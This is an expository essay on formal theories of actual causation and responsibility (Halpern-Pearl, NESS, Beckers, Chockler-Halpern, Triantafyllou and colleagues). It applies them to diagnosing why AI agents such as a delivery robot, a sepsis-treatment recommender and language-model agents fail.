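These rules don't refer to Suzy or Billy. Her throw comes out as a cause and his doesn't because the context puts hers at time 1 and his at time 2. The robot's equations are already close to this form, since B records whether the robot stopped at step 8 and L records whether the door stopped it at step 10. The order of the route, which is a fact about the world, favours the charger.

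Halpern and Hitchcock generally recommend separate variables for separate times. Suppose a careless camper will go camping in June and start a forest fire unless there is a fire in May. If a single variable has the values "no fire", "May fire" and "June fire", the equations are circular and imply that starting a fire in June would make the camper go camping. Using separate variables for May and June removes the problem. The same advice applies to an agent whose battery or memory changes from step to step.

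Finer timing can create causes that nobody wants, however. Suppose again that a headwind made the battery die at step 8 instead of step 9. Let H stand for the headwind and D₈ and D₉ for battery death at each step:

- D₈ = S and H
- D₉ = S and not D₈
- L = N and not D₈ and not D₉
- F = D₈ or D₉ or L

In the actual run, D₉ and L are both 0. If we hold them at 0 and remove the wind, F = 0, so the headwind is a cause of the failure under all three versions.

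Halpern and Pearl discuss a parallel case, in which a noise makes Suzy throw slightly later and so counts as a cause of the bottle shattering. They let the modeller list the *allowable settings* of the variables and ignore the rest. Here the modeller could rule out any setting in which an uncharged battery lasts past step 9, but can't rule out every setting that conflicts with the equations. In one such setting, the robot passes a locked door without a key. The modified version needs this setting to count the charger as a cause, and the updated version needs it to avoid counting the key as one. Someone has to decide that running out of power one step later is the same failure and that getting stuck at the door is a different one.

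### The main objection: the verdict depends on the model

The shorter model F = S or N has the same form as the fire in which either cause was enough, so under the modified version, both of the robot's omissions are parts of a cause. Halpern and Pearl conclude that a model of preemption must contain a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the real cause. They compare this to evidence in court, where a lawyer might show that one gunman rather than another killed the victim by pointing out that the bullet entered from the left. For the robot, the equivalent evidence is the record that it stopped at step 8.

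But a modeler can also invent a variable of this kind. Halpern takes the forest fire that either the lightning or the match was enough to start, and adds a variable for "match without lightning", so that the forest burns if there is lightning or a match without lightning. The new equations predict the same fires, but now the lightning is the only cause and the match isn't even part of a cause. He considers this a strength of the definition, because someone who adds that variable evidently cares whether the fire was due to lightning.

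The same move reverses the result for the robot. Let C = (S and not N), meaning "skipped only the charger", and let F = (N or C). These equations give the correct outcome for all four combinations of the robot's choices. On the failed run, C = 0. If we hold C at 0 and let the robot take the key, F = 0, so skipping the key is now a cause and skipping the charger is not.

This model breaks Halpern and Hitchcock's rule that different variables must not stand for logically related events. C only redescribes S and N, and the witness requires a robot that skipped the charger, took the key and yet did not skip only the charger, which is a contradiction. The original model satisfies the rule because battery death and being stopped at a door are separate physical events. "Match without lightning" is a less clear case, since it satisfies the rule only if it stands for a distinct way the fire could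 develop rather than being just a phrase.

They also suggest checking whether a verdict stays the same as more variables are added to the model. If it keeps changing, a lawyer could fairly attack any one of the models. If it stops changing, there is a strong reason to accept the model at which it stopped. They conjecture that new variables change a verdict only when they create a new causal path, as "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits" do, but leave the exact conditions as an open problem.

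Even the range of values a variable can take can affect what counts as a cause. In Dyrkolbotn's poisoning example, Julie gives a full dose and Jane gives half a dose. Under the modified version, Jane's half dose is part of a cause if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, but not if Julie could have given nothing. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's contribution should depend on options that Julie didn't take. The earlier versions have a similar weakness. In an example from Halpern, two companies put 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river where 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the earlier versions, the smaller polluter is a cause only if the larger one could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms. For an AI agent, the equivalent is the list of actions that the modeller treats as available at each step.

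Halpern and Pearl call the dependence on models "a feature of our model, not a bug". They argue that it rightly shifts the dispute to which model better represents the relevant parts of the world, and that people in court already argue this way. This is a good reply when the two sides disagree about facts, such as whose rock hit the bottle, but it is weaker when they agree on every fact and differ only over which variables to include. Halpern and Pearl concede that they have no general theory for choosing variables. A claim about what caused an agent's failure is therefore incomplete without the causal model it relies on.

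### Bogus prevention and normality

Better equations alone can't resolve some cases. In *bogus prevention*, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard who doesn't know this adds an antidote, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival, since there was no poison.

Yet the victim survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard adds the antidote, and both happened. The equations are the same as for the fire that either the lightning or the match was enough to start, with the assassin's restraint in place of the lightning and the antidote in place of the match. As Halpern points out, any definition that uses only the equations must therefore treat the antidote and the match alike. Under the earlier versions, both are causes. Under the modified version, the antidote is only part of a cause,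 but that isn't much of an improvement if parts of causes are what we normally call causes.

Halpern solves this by adding information about what is normal. He gives each *world* (a complete assignment of values to the variables) a rank κ, with higher numbers for stranger worlds. A contingency counts in AC2(a) only if there is a world s that fits it and is at least as normal as the actual world (κ(s) ≤ κ(actual)). The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine how an event might not have happened, they tend to undo what was exceptional rather than what was routine.

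His ranking for the coffee doesn't quite give the result he wants. It gives rank 0 to plain coffee, rank 1 to coffee with either poison or antidote, and rank 2 to coffee with both. The actual world, with antidote alone, has rank 1, but so does the world with poison alone, which the test must allow for the antidote to count as a cause. The rule allows ties, so the antidote still counts. Halpern himself notes that forbidding ties would create a different problem. If a candidate wins 6 to 5 and all voting patterns are equally normal, no voter would be a cause of the win. The simplest fix is to rank poisoning as less normal than adding an antidote. In his 2015 paper, Halpern suggests instead that the two worlds are incomparable, which also excludes the world with poison alone.

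The method works better for omissions. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors and the one assigned to Billy forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so by the equations all 100 omissions are causes of his illness. A fixed list of allowable settings can't exclude the other 99, because any of them would be to blame if Billy were their patient. With a ranking, a world in which the assigned doctor treats Billy is more normal than what happened, and a world in which another doctor treats him is less normal, so only the assigned doctor's omission remains a cause.

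The same issue arises in the robot example if the model includes a technician who could have fitted a fresh battery at step 7. Under the equations, the technician's absence caused the failure as much as skipping the charger did. If technicians don't normally turn up in the middle of a route, the ranking rules out the absence as a cause. Skipping the charger still counts as a cause, because there is a normal run in which the robot charges, takes the key and gets through the door. This relies on the 2008 wording, which requires only some world that fits the contingency. If we ranked the exact world that the modified test constructs, in which the robot passes the locked door without the key, skipping the charger might no longer count as a cause.

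Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that rankings may give the modeller too much freedom, because the modeller can make any claim of causation false by choosing a suitable ranking. They look for constraints in research on how people make causal judgments, which finds that people use norms about what usually happens, what is morally right, what an institution's rules permit, and how a part is supposed to function. In one experiment's scenario, a department let assistants, but not professors, take pens, and people were more inclined to treat the professor's taking a pen as a cause of the resulting problem than the assistant's. These norms can conflict. Skipping the charger is statistically normal for a robot that decides by tossing a coin, but it may still be a malfunction by the standards of the people who ordered the delivery.

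### The cost of finding a cause

A person can check every contingency by hand for five variables, but 30 variables that might be held fixed give 2³⁰ possible sets, about a billion. Halpern shows that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified version is NP-complete. Checking a proposed witness is quick, but every known method of deciding the question can take exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether several events together form a cause also requires ruling out every smaller set of those events. The earlier versions are harder still, because AC2(b) requires a further search through subsets to check even one proposed contingency.

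*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with sampling. Its example is a bank that rejects all women and checks the credit only of men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Changing only her gender wouldn't have got her the loan, because she would then have failed the credit check. Changing only her credit wouldn't have got her the loan either. But if we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan, so her gender was the cause.

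This method samples many sets of variables to hold fixed and averages how much each candidate cause matters across them. It agreed with the theory of actual causation on all ten checks in an artificial test model, and still worked on problems that the exact search could not finish within 60 minutes. Under certain conditions, a candidate's score is provably positive exactly when it is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. However, the sample can miss a rare but decisive set, and in the worst case, finding that set takes as much computation as the full search. The method reduces the computation needed to use a causal model, but it still requires one that can simulate alternatives, which may be difficult to get.

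### Rival definitions

Several rival definitions also hold variables at their actual values but use causal paths to limit which variables can be held. Christopher Hitchcock's 2001 definition picks one path from cause to outcome, freezes everything off that path, and applies the but-for test. It gives the usual verdicts on Suzy and the robot. Halpern objects with a case in which A switches on both B and C, either of which is enough to produce D. Without A there would be no D, so A passes the plain but-for test. But when we test the path through B, we freeze C, and D still happens without A. The same is true of the path through C with B frozen, so Hitchcock's definition does not count A as a cause of D.

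Ned Hall discusses a definition that allows contingencies that did not happen, provided that they leave every variable on the path from cause to effect unchanged. This is too strict for a vote in which two people vote yes, one yes is enough, and a machine counts the total. To see the first voter's effect, we have to remove the second vote, but this changes the count, which is on the path, from 2 to 1. Neither vote is therefore a cause under this definition. Both are causes under the earlier Halpern-Pearl versions, and both are parts of a cause under the modified one.

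Another family of definitions starts from sufficiency. Under the *NESS test*, which legal scholars developed, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) makes this precise by using the equation for each effect to determine what was sufficient, then linking direct causes into chains. Skipping the charger was sufficient for the robot's battery to die, and the battery's death was sufficient for failure. Neither step needs the missing key. The locked door doesn't matter, because a cause only has to be necessary to a set that was actually present, even if another set would have taken over without it.

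The NESS test thus gives the right result for the robot without using an impossible run. In the fire where either cause was enough, it also treats the lightning as a full cause, whereas the modified Halpern-Pearl version treats it as only part of one. But the test has no special way to handle bogus prevention, because the antidote was sufficient for survival according to the equations. Its chains can also be misleading when a later decision reacts to an earlier one.

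"Sufficient" is ambiguous. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) gives six formal meanings of it and two of "necessary", combines them into twelve definitions of causation, and argues that one is better than the rest. He criticizes Pearl's successors for judging definitions mostly by how they classify examples, which he says has failed to produce agreement.

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, goes further and derives a definition from the purpose of causal claims, which he takes to be learning and communicating causal models. He argues that because any model might be wrong in its details, we should also care about what would follow from simpler versions of it. On his definition, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it in some suitable simplification of the model. He simplifies a model by removing arrows from the causal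 graph and replacing their influence with chance. He also limits which arrows can be removed. For instance, the simplification must keep every case of dependence in the full model.

Beckers's models can include chance because an equation may give a set of possible values instead of one. In the rock-throwing case, he removes the arrow from "Billy's rock hits" to the bottle. The bottle then shatters if Suzy's rock hits, and otherwise may or may not shatter. Without her throw it might not have shattered, so her throw is a cause. For the robot, he likewise removes the arrow from L to F. If the robot had charged, it might have finished, while the key no longer has any connection to the outcome. Beckers reaches the same verdicts as the modified Halpern-Pearl definition without needing to hold the door's effect at zero. He reports that his new definition agrees almost entirely with his earlier one.

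The difference matters more when the world involves chance. Suppose the door is unlocked at random on some arrivals. In a standard model, the context must determine whether the door would have been unlocked on this run, although the robot never reached it. Beckers's model does not determine this, so a robot that had charged might have finished even without the key. That possibility is enough to make the failure depend on skipping the charger, without any simplification.

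Two papers dispute Beckers's account of chance. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) defines "what would have happened" differently and argues that only its version preserves the predictive power of causal statements. It suggests that Beckers's version is closer to David Lewis's, which considers worlds that differ from the actual one only in that the supposition is true. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) objects that it is unclear how his models would represent various features of changing situations, and instead uses the situation calculus, a logical language for sequences of actions.

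## What changes when later decisions react to earlier ones?

The delivery robot tossed a separate coin at each stop, so its choice at the key never depended on what it had done at the charger. Most agents' later choices do depend on their earlier ones, because early actions change what the agents see later. Suppose the robot instead checks its battery at step 4 and collects the key only if it has charged. It skips the charger, so it skips the key too, and its battery dies at step 8 as before.

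If the agent charges but we hold its later choice fixed, it still skips the key and gets stuck at the door. If we let that choice respond to the charged battery, the agent takes the key and finishes. Skipping the charger therefore passes the but-for test as a cause of the failure only if we let later steps respond.

Letting later decisions respond when we change an earlier one can hide that the earlier decision was a cause, if a later one would have done the same harm by another route. It still seems like the natural rule, since the later decisions really would have responded. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, propose a rule for deciding which later actions should count as causes.

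### Recording what each agent acted on

The analysis starts from a standard model in which several agents act together, each seeing only part of the situation. At every step the world is in some state, each agent receives an observation, and the agents' joint action determines how likely each next state is. Each agent bases its decisions on an *information state*, which might contain everything it has seen and done, or only a few facts. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each information state.

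To turn this into a structural causal model, they replace the probabilities with equations that contain noise terms. Writing g for each equation's function and U for its noise, we have, for agent i at step t:

- Sₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, U): the state depends on the previous state and everyone's actions.
- Oₜ = g(Sₜ, U): the observations depend on the state.
- Iᵢ,ₜ = g(Iᵢ,ₜ₋₁, Aᵢ,ₜ₋₁, Oᵢ,ₜ, U): the agent updates its information state with its last action and new observation.
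- Aᵢ,ₜ = g(Iᵢ,ₜ, U): the agent acts on its information state.

The noise terms make up the context, and each context produces exactly one run. To find a counterfactual run, we intervene on one action, keep the noise the same and solve the equations again. Later actions then respond automatically, because the information states change. If we want to hold a later action fixed, we intervene on it as well. (Different equations can fit the same probabilities and still disagree about the counterfactual run. For their experiments, the three researchers chose one family of equations, called Gumbel-max models.)

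### The assassin who gets a second chance

In their first example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water before dinner. The assassin's policy is to poison it at each chance unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies.

If we change only the first action, the assassin finds clean water at the second chance and poisons it then, so the victim still dies. We have to block both chances to save the victim. If a but-for cause can include several actions, the cause of death is that the assassin poisoned the water at the first chance and did not poison it at the second. It is absurd to count leaving the water alone as part of the cause of a poisoning.

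Triantafyllou and colleagues trace the mistake to a difference between two situations. The second action we have to block is the one the assassin would have taken on finding clean water, whereas the assassin actually found poisoned water. They propose a requirement called *counterfactual eligibility*, which says that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent has the same information state at that step in the actual run and in the run where the outcome doesn't occur. The second action fails this requirement, so it belongs in the contingency instead.

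The modified Halpern-Pearl definition also handles this example well. With the second action held at its actual value, "don't poison", the first poisoning alone counts as the cause.

### The bodyguard whom the assassin is watching

The second example is a problem for the modified definition. A bodyguard puts an antidote into either the victim's water or the victim's wine. The assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard puts the antidote into the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

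Poisoning the wine passes the but-for test, since the antidote would have neutralised poison in the water. The bodyguard's choice to put the antidote in the water fails the test, because if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. But the modified definition lets us keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote to the wine as well, which saves the victim. The bodyguard's choice is therefore a cause of death under this definition, and also under the two earlier versions.

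Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. That objection can't be enough by itself, because Suzy also had no control over whether the bottle broke, since Billy's rock was on its way. Their better argument is that the assassin put the poison in the wine only because the antidote was in the water. Holding the poison in the wine while moving the antidote keeps the assassin's action but removes the reason for it.

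The problem arises because the modified definition requires the cause to be minimal but doesn't require the contingency to be. Here the contingency, poison in the wine, is already a cause by itself. The proposed fix is to require the cause and contingency *together* to be minimal, so a larger selection of actions doesn't count if a smaller selection from it would suffice.

Ranking worlds by how normal they are doesn't help. Given that the assassin is watching, a world with poison and antidote in the same drink is abnormal, but the victim survives only in such worlds. If we exclude those worlds, even poisoning the wine no longer counts as a cause.

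### The new definition and its limits

The definition that they build from these two requirements takes a but-for cause and sorts its actions into two groups. A set of actions A is an actual cause of an outcome, under a contingency W, if:

- **AC1:** A and W together form a but-for cause. Changing all of these actions, in some way, prevents the outcome, and changing any smaller selection of them does not.
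- **AC2:** For every action in A, the agent's information state is the same in the changed run as in the actual run.
- **AC3:** For every action in W, the agent's information state is different in the changed run.

| Event | But-for test, allowing sets | Modified Halpern-Pearl | 2022 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the water at the first chance | part of a cause | cause | cause |
| Leaving it alone at the second chance | part of a cause | no | no |
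| Putting poison in the wine | cause | cause | cause |
| Putting the antidote in the water | no | cause | no |

The examples were designed to favour these verdicts, so other cases are a better test. Triantafyllou and colleagues open their paper with a case from Halpern, in which an assassin poisons the coffee only if the bodyguard has already added an antidote. The victim survives. Both the modified Halpern-Pearl definition and the new one count the antidote as a cause of survival, although there would have been no poison without it. The victim would die only if we removed the antidote and kept the poison. Removing the antidote changes what the assassin sees, so the new definition treats the poison as the contingency and the antidote as the cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues say that normality rankings can be added to their definition, and it needs them in this case.

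The original coin-tossing robot is a harder test. Only actions can appear in A or W, so we can't hold fixed the fact that the door did not stop the robot. The smallest set of changes that prevents failure is charging and taking the key. If the robot doesn't know at step 4 whether it has charged, its information is the same in both runs. Not charging and not taking the key are then together the cause, even though the missing key played no role in the failure.

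If the robot does know, taking the key moves into the contingency and skipping the charger becomes the cause. This is the usual verdict, but it depends on the order of the stops. Suppose the key is at step 2, the charger is at step 4, and the robot knows whether it has the key. The battery still dies before the robot reaches the door, yet under the definition, skipping the key now counts as the cause of the failure. We can avoid this by asking instead what caused the battery to die, since charging alone would have prevented that. The definition accounts for how decisions react to one another, but the model still has to record how the failure actually happened.

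If an agent remembers everything it has done, changing one of its actions changes its information state at every later step. Among any set of its actions, only the earliest can then be part of the cause. Many language-model agents work like this, because they base each decision on the full transcript so far. When such an agent works alone, two of its steps can never count as joint causes of a failure under the definition.

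### How often the definitions disagree

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each player starts with cards numbered 1 to N. In every round the players see a prize card, also worth 1 to N, and each plays one card. The team with the higher total wins the prize. The researchers studied the two players on one team as agents and treated the other team as part of the environment. A player's information state held its remaining cards, the current prize and whether its team was winning.

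Even an uneventful game's outcome can have many causes. In one game, each player had five cards, the prizes came up in descending order, and every player matched the prize in every round, so the game ended 0–0. Under the new definition, 19 combinations of causes, alternative actions and contingencies explained why the agents had not won. For example, one agent's opening 5 was a cause by itself. If the agent had played a 1 instead, its team would have lost the first prize but won the game by a point, because the later rounds would have gone differently.

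The main experiment covered 50 games for each hand size from four to eight cards, and the agents lost or drew every game. With six cards each, the two agents took 12 actions per game. In at least half of those games, the causes under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition included two or more ineligible actions, and those under the but-for definition included three or more. At least half of those games also had four or more causes that violated the joint minimality requirement, out of a typical total of about 13.

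These errors affect how much responsibility each agent gets. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a score that gives an agent m/k if it took m of the actions in a cause, where k is the number of actions in the cause and contingency combined. The agent's final score is its highest over all causes. The largest total shift in the two agents' scores from correcting the causes in any game was 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method. Correcting the minimality errors changed the Chockler-Halpern score in only 1 of 250 games.

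That score has its own problem with reactive agents, because having a backup plan can lower an agent's blame. An assassin gets a score of 1 for the poisoning if he would have tried only once, but 1/2 if he would have tried again, because blocking the second attempt adds an action to the contingency. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this advantage by leaving an agent's own contingency actions out of k, and they average over many causes instead of taking the highest score.

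The Goofspiel results are good evidence that the choice of definition matters in an ordinary game with simple players. They are weaker evidence that the new definition is right, because the researchers used their own two requirements to decide what counted as an error and didn't compare the verdicts with anyone else's judgment.

### Making the search affordable

The 2022 experiments tried every combination of up to four changed actions, an approach that quickly becomes impractical. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to explore promising moves first. Their search picks a step, an agent and a different action, then either stops or adds another change. When a set of changes prevents the loss, the search drops the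 larger sets that contain it, since they can't be minimal.

In the card game Euchre with ten cards per player, the new method needed at most 420,000 simulated game steps to find the exact responsibility scores, while an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion. In Spades, the figures were 350,000 and 6.2 billion. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the exhaustive search's total includes the steps needed to confirm its answer, and the new method can't confirm its answer. A simple search through the same tree also tended to find the right scores early. Compared with that search, the new method needed about a fifth as many steps in one setting and at least 30% fewer in four others.

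All of this assumes the context is known, including the chance events behind every player's choices. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic withheld it, they drew ten possible contexts that fitted the observed game and averaged the scores. More than 75% of attempts came within 0.25 of the correct scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large margin when a score of 0.5 could mean sharing a cause equally. The record of the game doesn't contain enough information to recover the context, so more computing time wouldn't remove the error.

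### Splitting an effect between agents and environment

We can measure how much of an effect depends on later actions responding to earlier ones, instead of choosing between holding the later actions fixed and letting them respond. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) consider an AI that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override it. Suppose a different recommendation would have saved the patient. The alternative treatment might have been better, or it might have been so odd that the clinician would have overridden it.

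One can try to isolate the clinician's part by giving the patient the original treatment, showing the clinician the alternative recommendation, and holding the AI's later actions fixed. This fails for some clinicians, who decide whether to override by looking only at the patient. They would see no difference in the patient, so this method would always find that their responses had no effect.

The researchers therefore compare three versions of the run. In the first, the AI makes the alternative recommendation and everyone responds to it. The second is the actual run. The third keeps the AI's actual actions but gives the clinician the later actions from the first. The clinician's part of the effect is the difference in outcome between the third version and the actual run. In simulations where the clinician had fairly high trust in the AI, the researchers looked at changes to the AI's actions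 that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. For close to 40% of these changes, the clinician's part alone was above 75 points.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use the same idea to split the whole effect of an action. Let Y(x, z) be the expected outcome if the agent takes action x but all later actions are the ones that would have followed action z. If a is the actual action and a′ the alternative, then

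Y(a′, a′) − Y(a, a) = [Y(a, a′) − Y(a, a)] + [Y(a′, a′) − Y(a, a′)]

The first bracket is the part that runs through later decisions, including those of the agent whose action we changed. The second is the part that runs through the environment.

In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10 and put the patient on mechanical ventilation, and the treatment failed. Giving drugs to raise blood pressure instead would have had about an 82% chance of success. Of the effect of switching treatments, 54.4% came through the patient's condition and 45.6% through later decisions by the AI and the clinician.

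The Shapley value divides the second part between the two by averaging how much each agent adds over every order in which the agents could be included. The AI's later responses received the larger share. If we expect clinicians to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will react, the clinician in this case should bear 73.5% of the blame for the action instead of all of it.

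The percentages can depend on which change we make first, as the reactive robot shows. Charging would have raised its outcome from 0 to 1. If we first change only the later decision, the robot takes the key but its battery still dies, so the first bracket is 0 and the environment gets all the credit. We could equally change the environment first. The robot would then charge, skip the key and get stuck at the door, so the later decision would get all the credit. Neither change helps without the other, and the formula credits whichever comes second. The 54.4% could also change if the order were reversed.

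In a larger test, the researchers found 8,728 alternative actions across 600 failed treatments. Each would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. When the researchers measured the AI's and the clinician's parts separately, the two did not add up to their combined part, with gaps of up to 95%. The Shapley value is needed because its shares always add up. The clinician's share fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode it. A sensible measure has to show this pattern, but the result is little evidence about real hospitals because the patients and decision makers were simulated.

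Another experiment used a language model to direct two simulated actors that collected and delivered objects. Making one actor pick up a green object instead of a pink one had the same total effect as making the language model tell it to. But when the researchers changed the instruction, the whole effect ran through later decisions, because an instruction doesn't affect the environment until an actor follows it. When they changed the actor's action, part of the effect ran directly through the environment. Two reports on the same failure could therefore break down the effect differently simply because one changed the instruction and the other changed the action.

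### When there is no model of the policies

Every method above requires knowing what each agent would have done in situations that never arose. The 2022 paper assumes that the policies are given, and describes dropping this assumption as critical for practical use. Small errors may be tolerable. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated six agents moving through a graph and still got fairly accurate results, especially for small effects, when their estimates of each agent's probability of acting at random were off by up to 5 percentage points.

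Software agents have an advantage here, because an investigator can often rerun the real policy. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) models a language-model agent and its environment together, and notes that only the agent's half of the model describes how the system truly works. The investigator still has to estimate the environment. Rerunning the agent is also slow. In the two-actor experiment, the language model accounted for more than 90% of the time needed to produce each counterfactual run.

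Rerunning the policy also leaves open which later steps to hold fixed. *Causal Agent Replay* samples a new action at one step, then has the agent make all later decisions again. An early, irrelevant step can then appear to matter, because resampling it also resamples the later step that decided the outcome. Isolating a step's direct effect would require keeping the same chance events in both runs, which is hard once the transcripts differ.

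Sometimes an investigator can rerun the agent but not the environment it acted in. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replace one step of a failed run and work out what follows. They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). But they could rerun the later steps only for programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, they relied on a prediction that the changed run would succeed.

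People's responses are the hardest part to rerun, so Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, keep them fixed. They take a finished conversation, replace one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged", and replay the user's recorded messages while the model answers afresh. They studied 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when given the whole task at once. In 63.7% of them, replacing at least one reply improved the result. Among those with a pass-or-fail task, 48.4% could be turned from failure to success.

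These figures probably overstate how often a particular reply was to blame. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six changes in each, so some would have improved after almost any disturbance. They also kept the user's later messages fixed, though a real user who received "Acknowledged" instead of an answer might well have written something else. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their effects exclude any change in the user's behaviour.

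Other researchers compare behaviour with a standard instead of predicting it. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) assume that the other agents would have done their best to prevent the harm. In their example, two self-driving cars meet at a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If the cars had braked, the first would have had a 0.2 probability of failing to stop and the second 0.6. The first car gets a responsibility score of 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was better able to stop.

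*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter standard, under which agents are responsible only if they had a strategy that guaranteed prevention whatever the others did. The bodyguard had no such strategy, so this standard also clears the bodyguard. But it would still clear the bodyguard if the assassin had always poisoned the wine without looking, even though moving the antidote to the wine would then have saved the victim, making the bodyguard's choice an ordinary but-for cause. Neither approach needs a model of what the others would have done, because both assess who was able to prevent the harm, not what caused it.

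Even a perfect model of agents' current policies may be the wrong model for planning a repair. *Discovering Agents* (2022) distinguishes changes made after agents have settled on their policies from changes that agents know about beforehand and can adapt to. To explain a past failure, we normally want the first kind, in which the clinician sees a different recommendation and responds according to existing habits. An engineer who plans to correct the AI's advice on ventilation needs to consider the second kind, because clinicians who hear about the correction may start to override the AI less often, including on treatments that the engineer hasn't touched.

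## What if no single step caused the failure?

Under the definitions so far, the cause of a failure is a step, or a few steps, that made the difference. Some failures have no such step. An agent may lose a little time at many points, or go a long time without doing something it could have done at any moment. It may also have a habit that is present in every run but does harm only in some.

### Ten wasted steps

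Suppose the delivery robot has charged its battery and taken the key. It has 33 steps before the deadline and needs 30 of them for driving, so it can waste at most three. It stands still for no reason at ten different steps, and the parcel is late.

None of the ten wasted steps passes the but-for test, because removing any one of them would still leave nine. Holding other steps at their actual values doesn't help, since a wasted step held at its actual value is still wasted. We have to change seven steps to get from ten down to three, so under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, any seven of the ten form a cause, and each step is only part of a cause. There are 10!/(7! × 3!) = 120 ways to choose seven steps from ten, so the definition gives 120 causes.

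The list of 120 sets is correct but nearly useless. A reader learns more from being told that the robot wasted ten steps and could have wasted only three and still made the delivery. It follows that changing any seven of the wasted steps would have saved the delivery, but changing only six would not. This also shows the size of the problem, which a reader of the list would have to work out by comparing the sets.

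The theory can produce something close to that sentence if we add a variable for the robot's delay. Let D be the number of steps it is behind schedule, so that the delivery fails if D is 4 or more. Then D = 10 is a cause by itself, since setting D to 3 prevents the failure. D is distinct from the ten wasted steps, because we can measure the delay with a clock, and driving faster could reduce it without changing any of those steps.

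The answer changes if the customer's system cancels the order as soon as on-time delivery becomes impossible. The fourth of the ten wasted steps then triggers the cancellation, and the last six come too late to matter, like Billy's rock. If the model has a variable for each moment at which the cancellation could have happened, each of the first four steps is a full cause and the last six are not causes. An investigator therefore has to know whether the failure depended on the total or on the moment when the total crossed a limit.

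Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition for agents that react to their own earlier steps also favours early steps, but for a worse reason. If the robot remembers what it has done, only the earliest of any seven changed steps can count as a cause. The earliest of seven steps out of ten is always one of the first four, so the last six never count as causes, even when only the total matters.

### How responsible is each step?

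Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no question with a number. (The score for whole agents in the previous section grew out of it.) If an event is a cause, its *degree of responsibility* is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. If the event isn't a cause, the degree is 0. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six voters has a degree of 1. When the vote is 11–0, five others have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. For the robot, we have to change six other wasted steps, which leaves four, and then the remaining step decides the outcome. Each wasted step has a degree of 1/7.

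Chockler and Halpern use the same number to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If a program works as long as a condition holds in at least one state, and it holds in three, each of those states has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the program still works if the condition fails in any two of them. The robot's 1/7 can be read the same way, except that it measures how robust the failure is, since the robot would still have failed after any six repairs.

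The figure of 1/7 is less helpful as a measure of how bad a step was. It would be the same if the robot had wasted 107 steps and could have wasted 100 without failing. The degrees also don't add up to 1, since ten steps at 1/7 make 10/7. (The Shapley value would give each step 1/10.) The degree also falls as the robot's behaviour gets worse. If the robot wastes four steps, each has a degree of 1. If it wastes all 33, 30 must change, so each has a degree of 1/30. An engineer who searches the logs for steps with a high degree will therefore find them when the robot narrowly fails but miss the worst failures.

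Scoring the whole agent avoids this, because the robot took all seven steps in each cause and so gets 7/7. For a failure that builds up gradually, the whole agent seems the right level at which to assign responsibility. But when there is only one agent, this score doesn't help anyone find the fault.

The degree also depends on which imaginary situations the modeller allows. In the original story of the skipped charger, the failure depends on the charger if we hold fixed that the door did not stop the robot. This changes nothing else in the story, so skipping the charger has a degree of 1. If the modeller rules out a robot passing a locked door without a key, we also have to give the robot the key, and this extra change lowers the degree to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same two values for Suzy's throw.

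Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame* for cases where the agent didn't know what its action would lead to. It is the agent's average degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible beforehand, weighted by how likely it thought each was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10.

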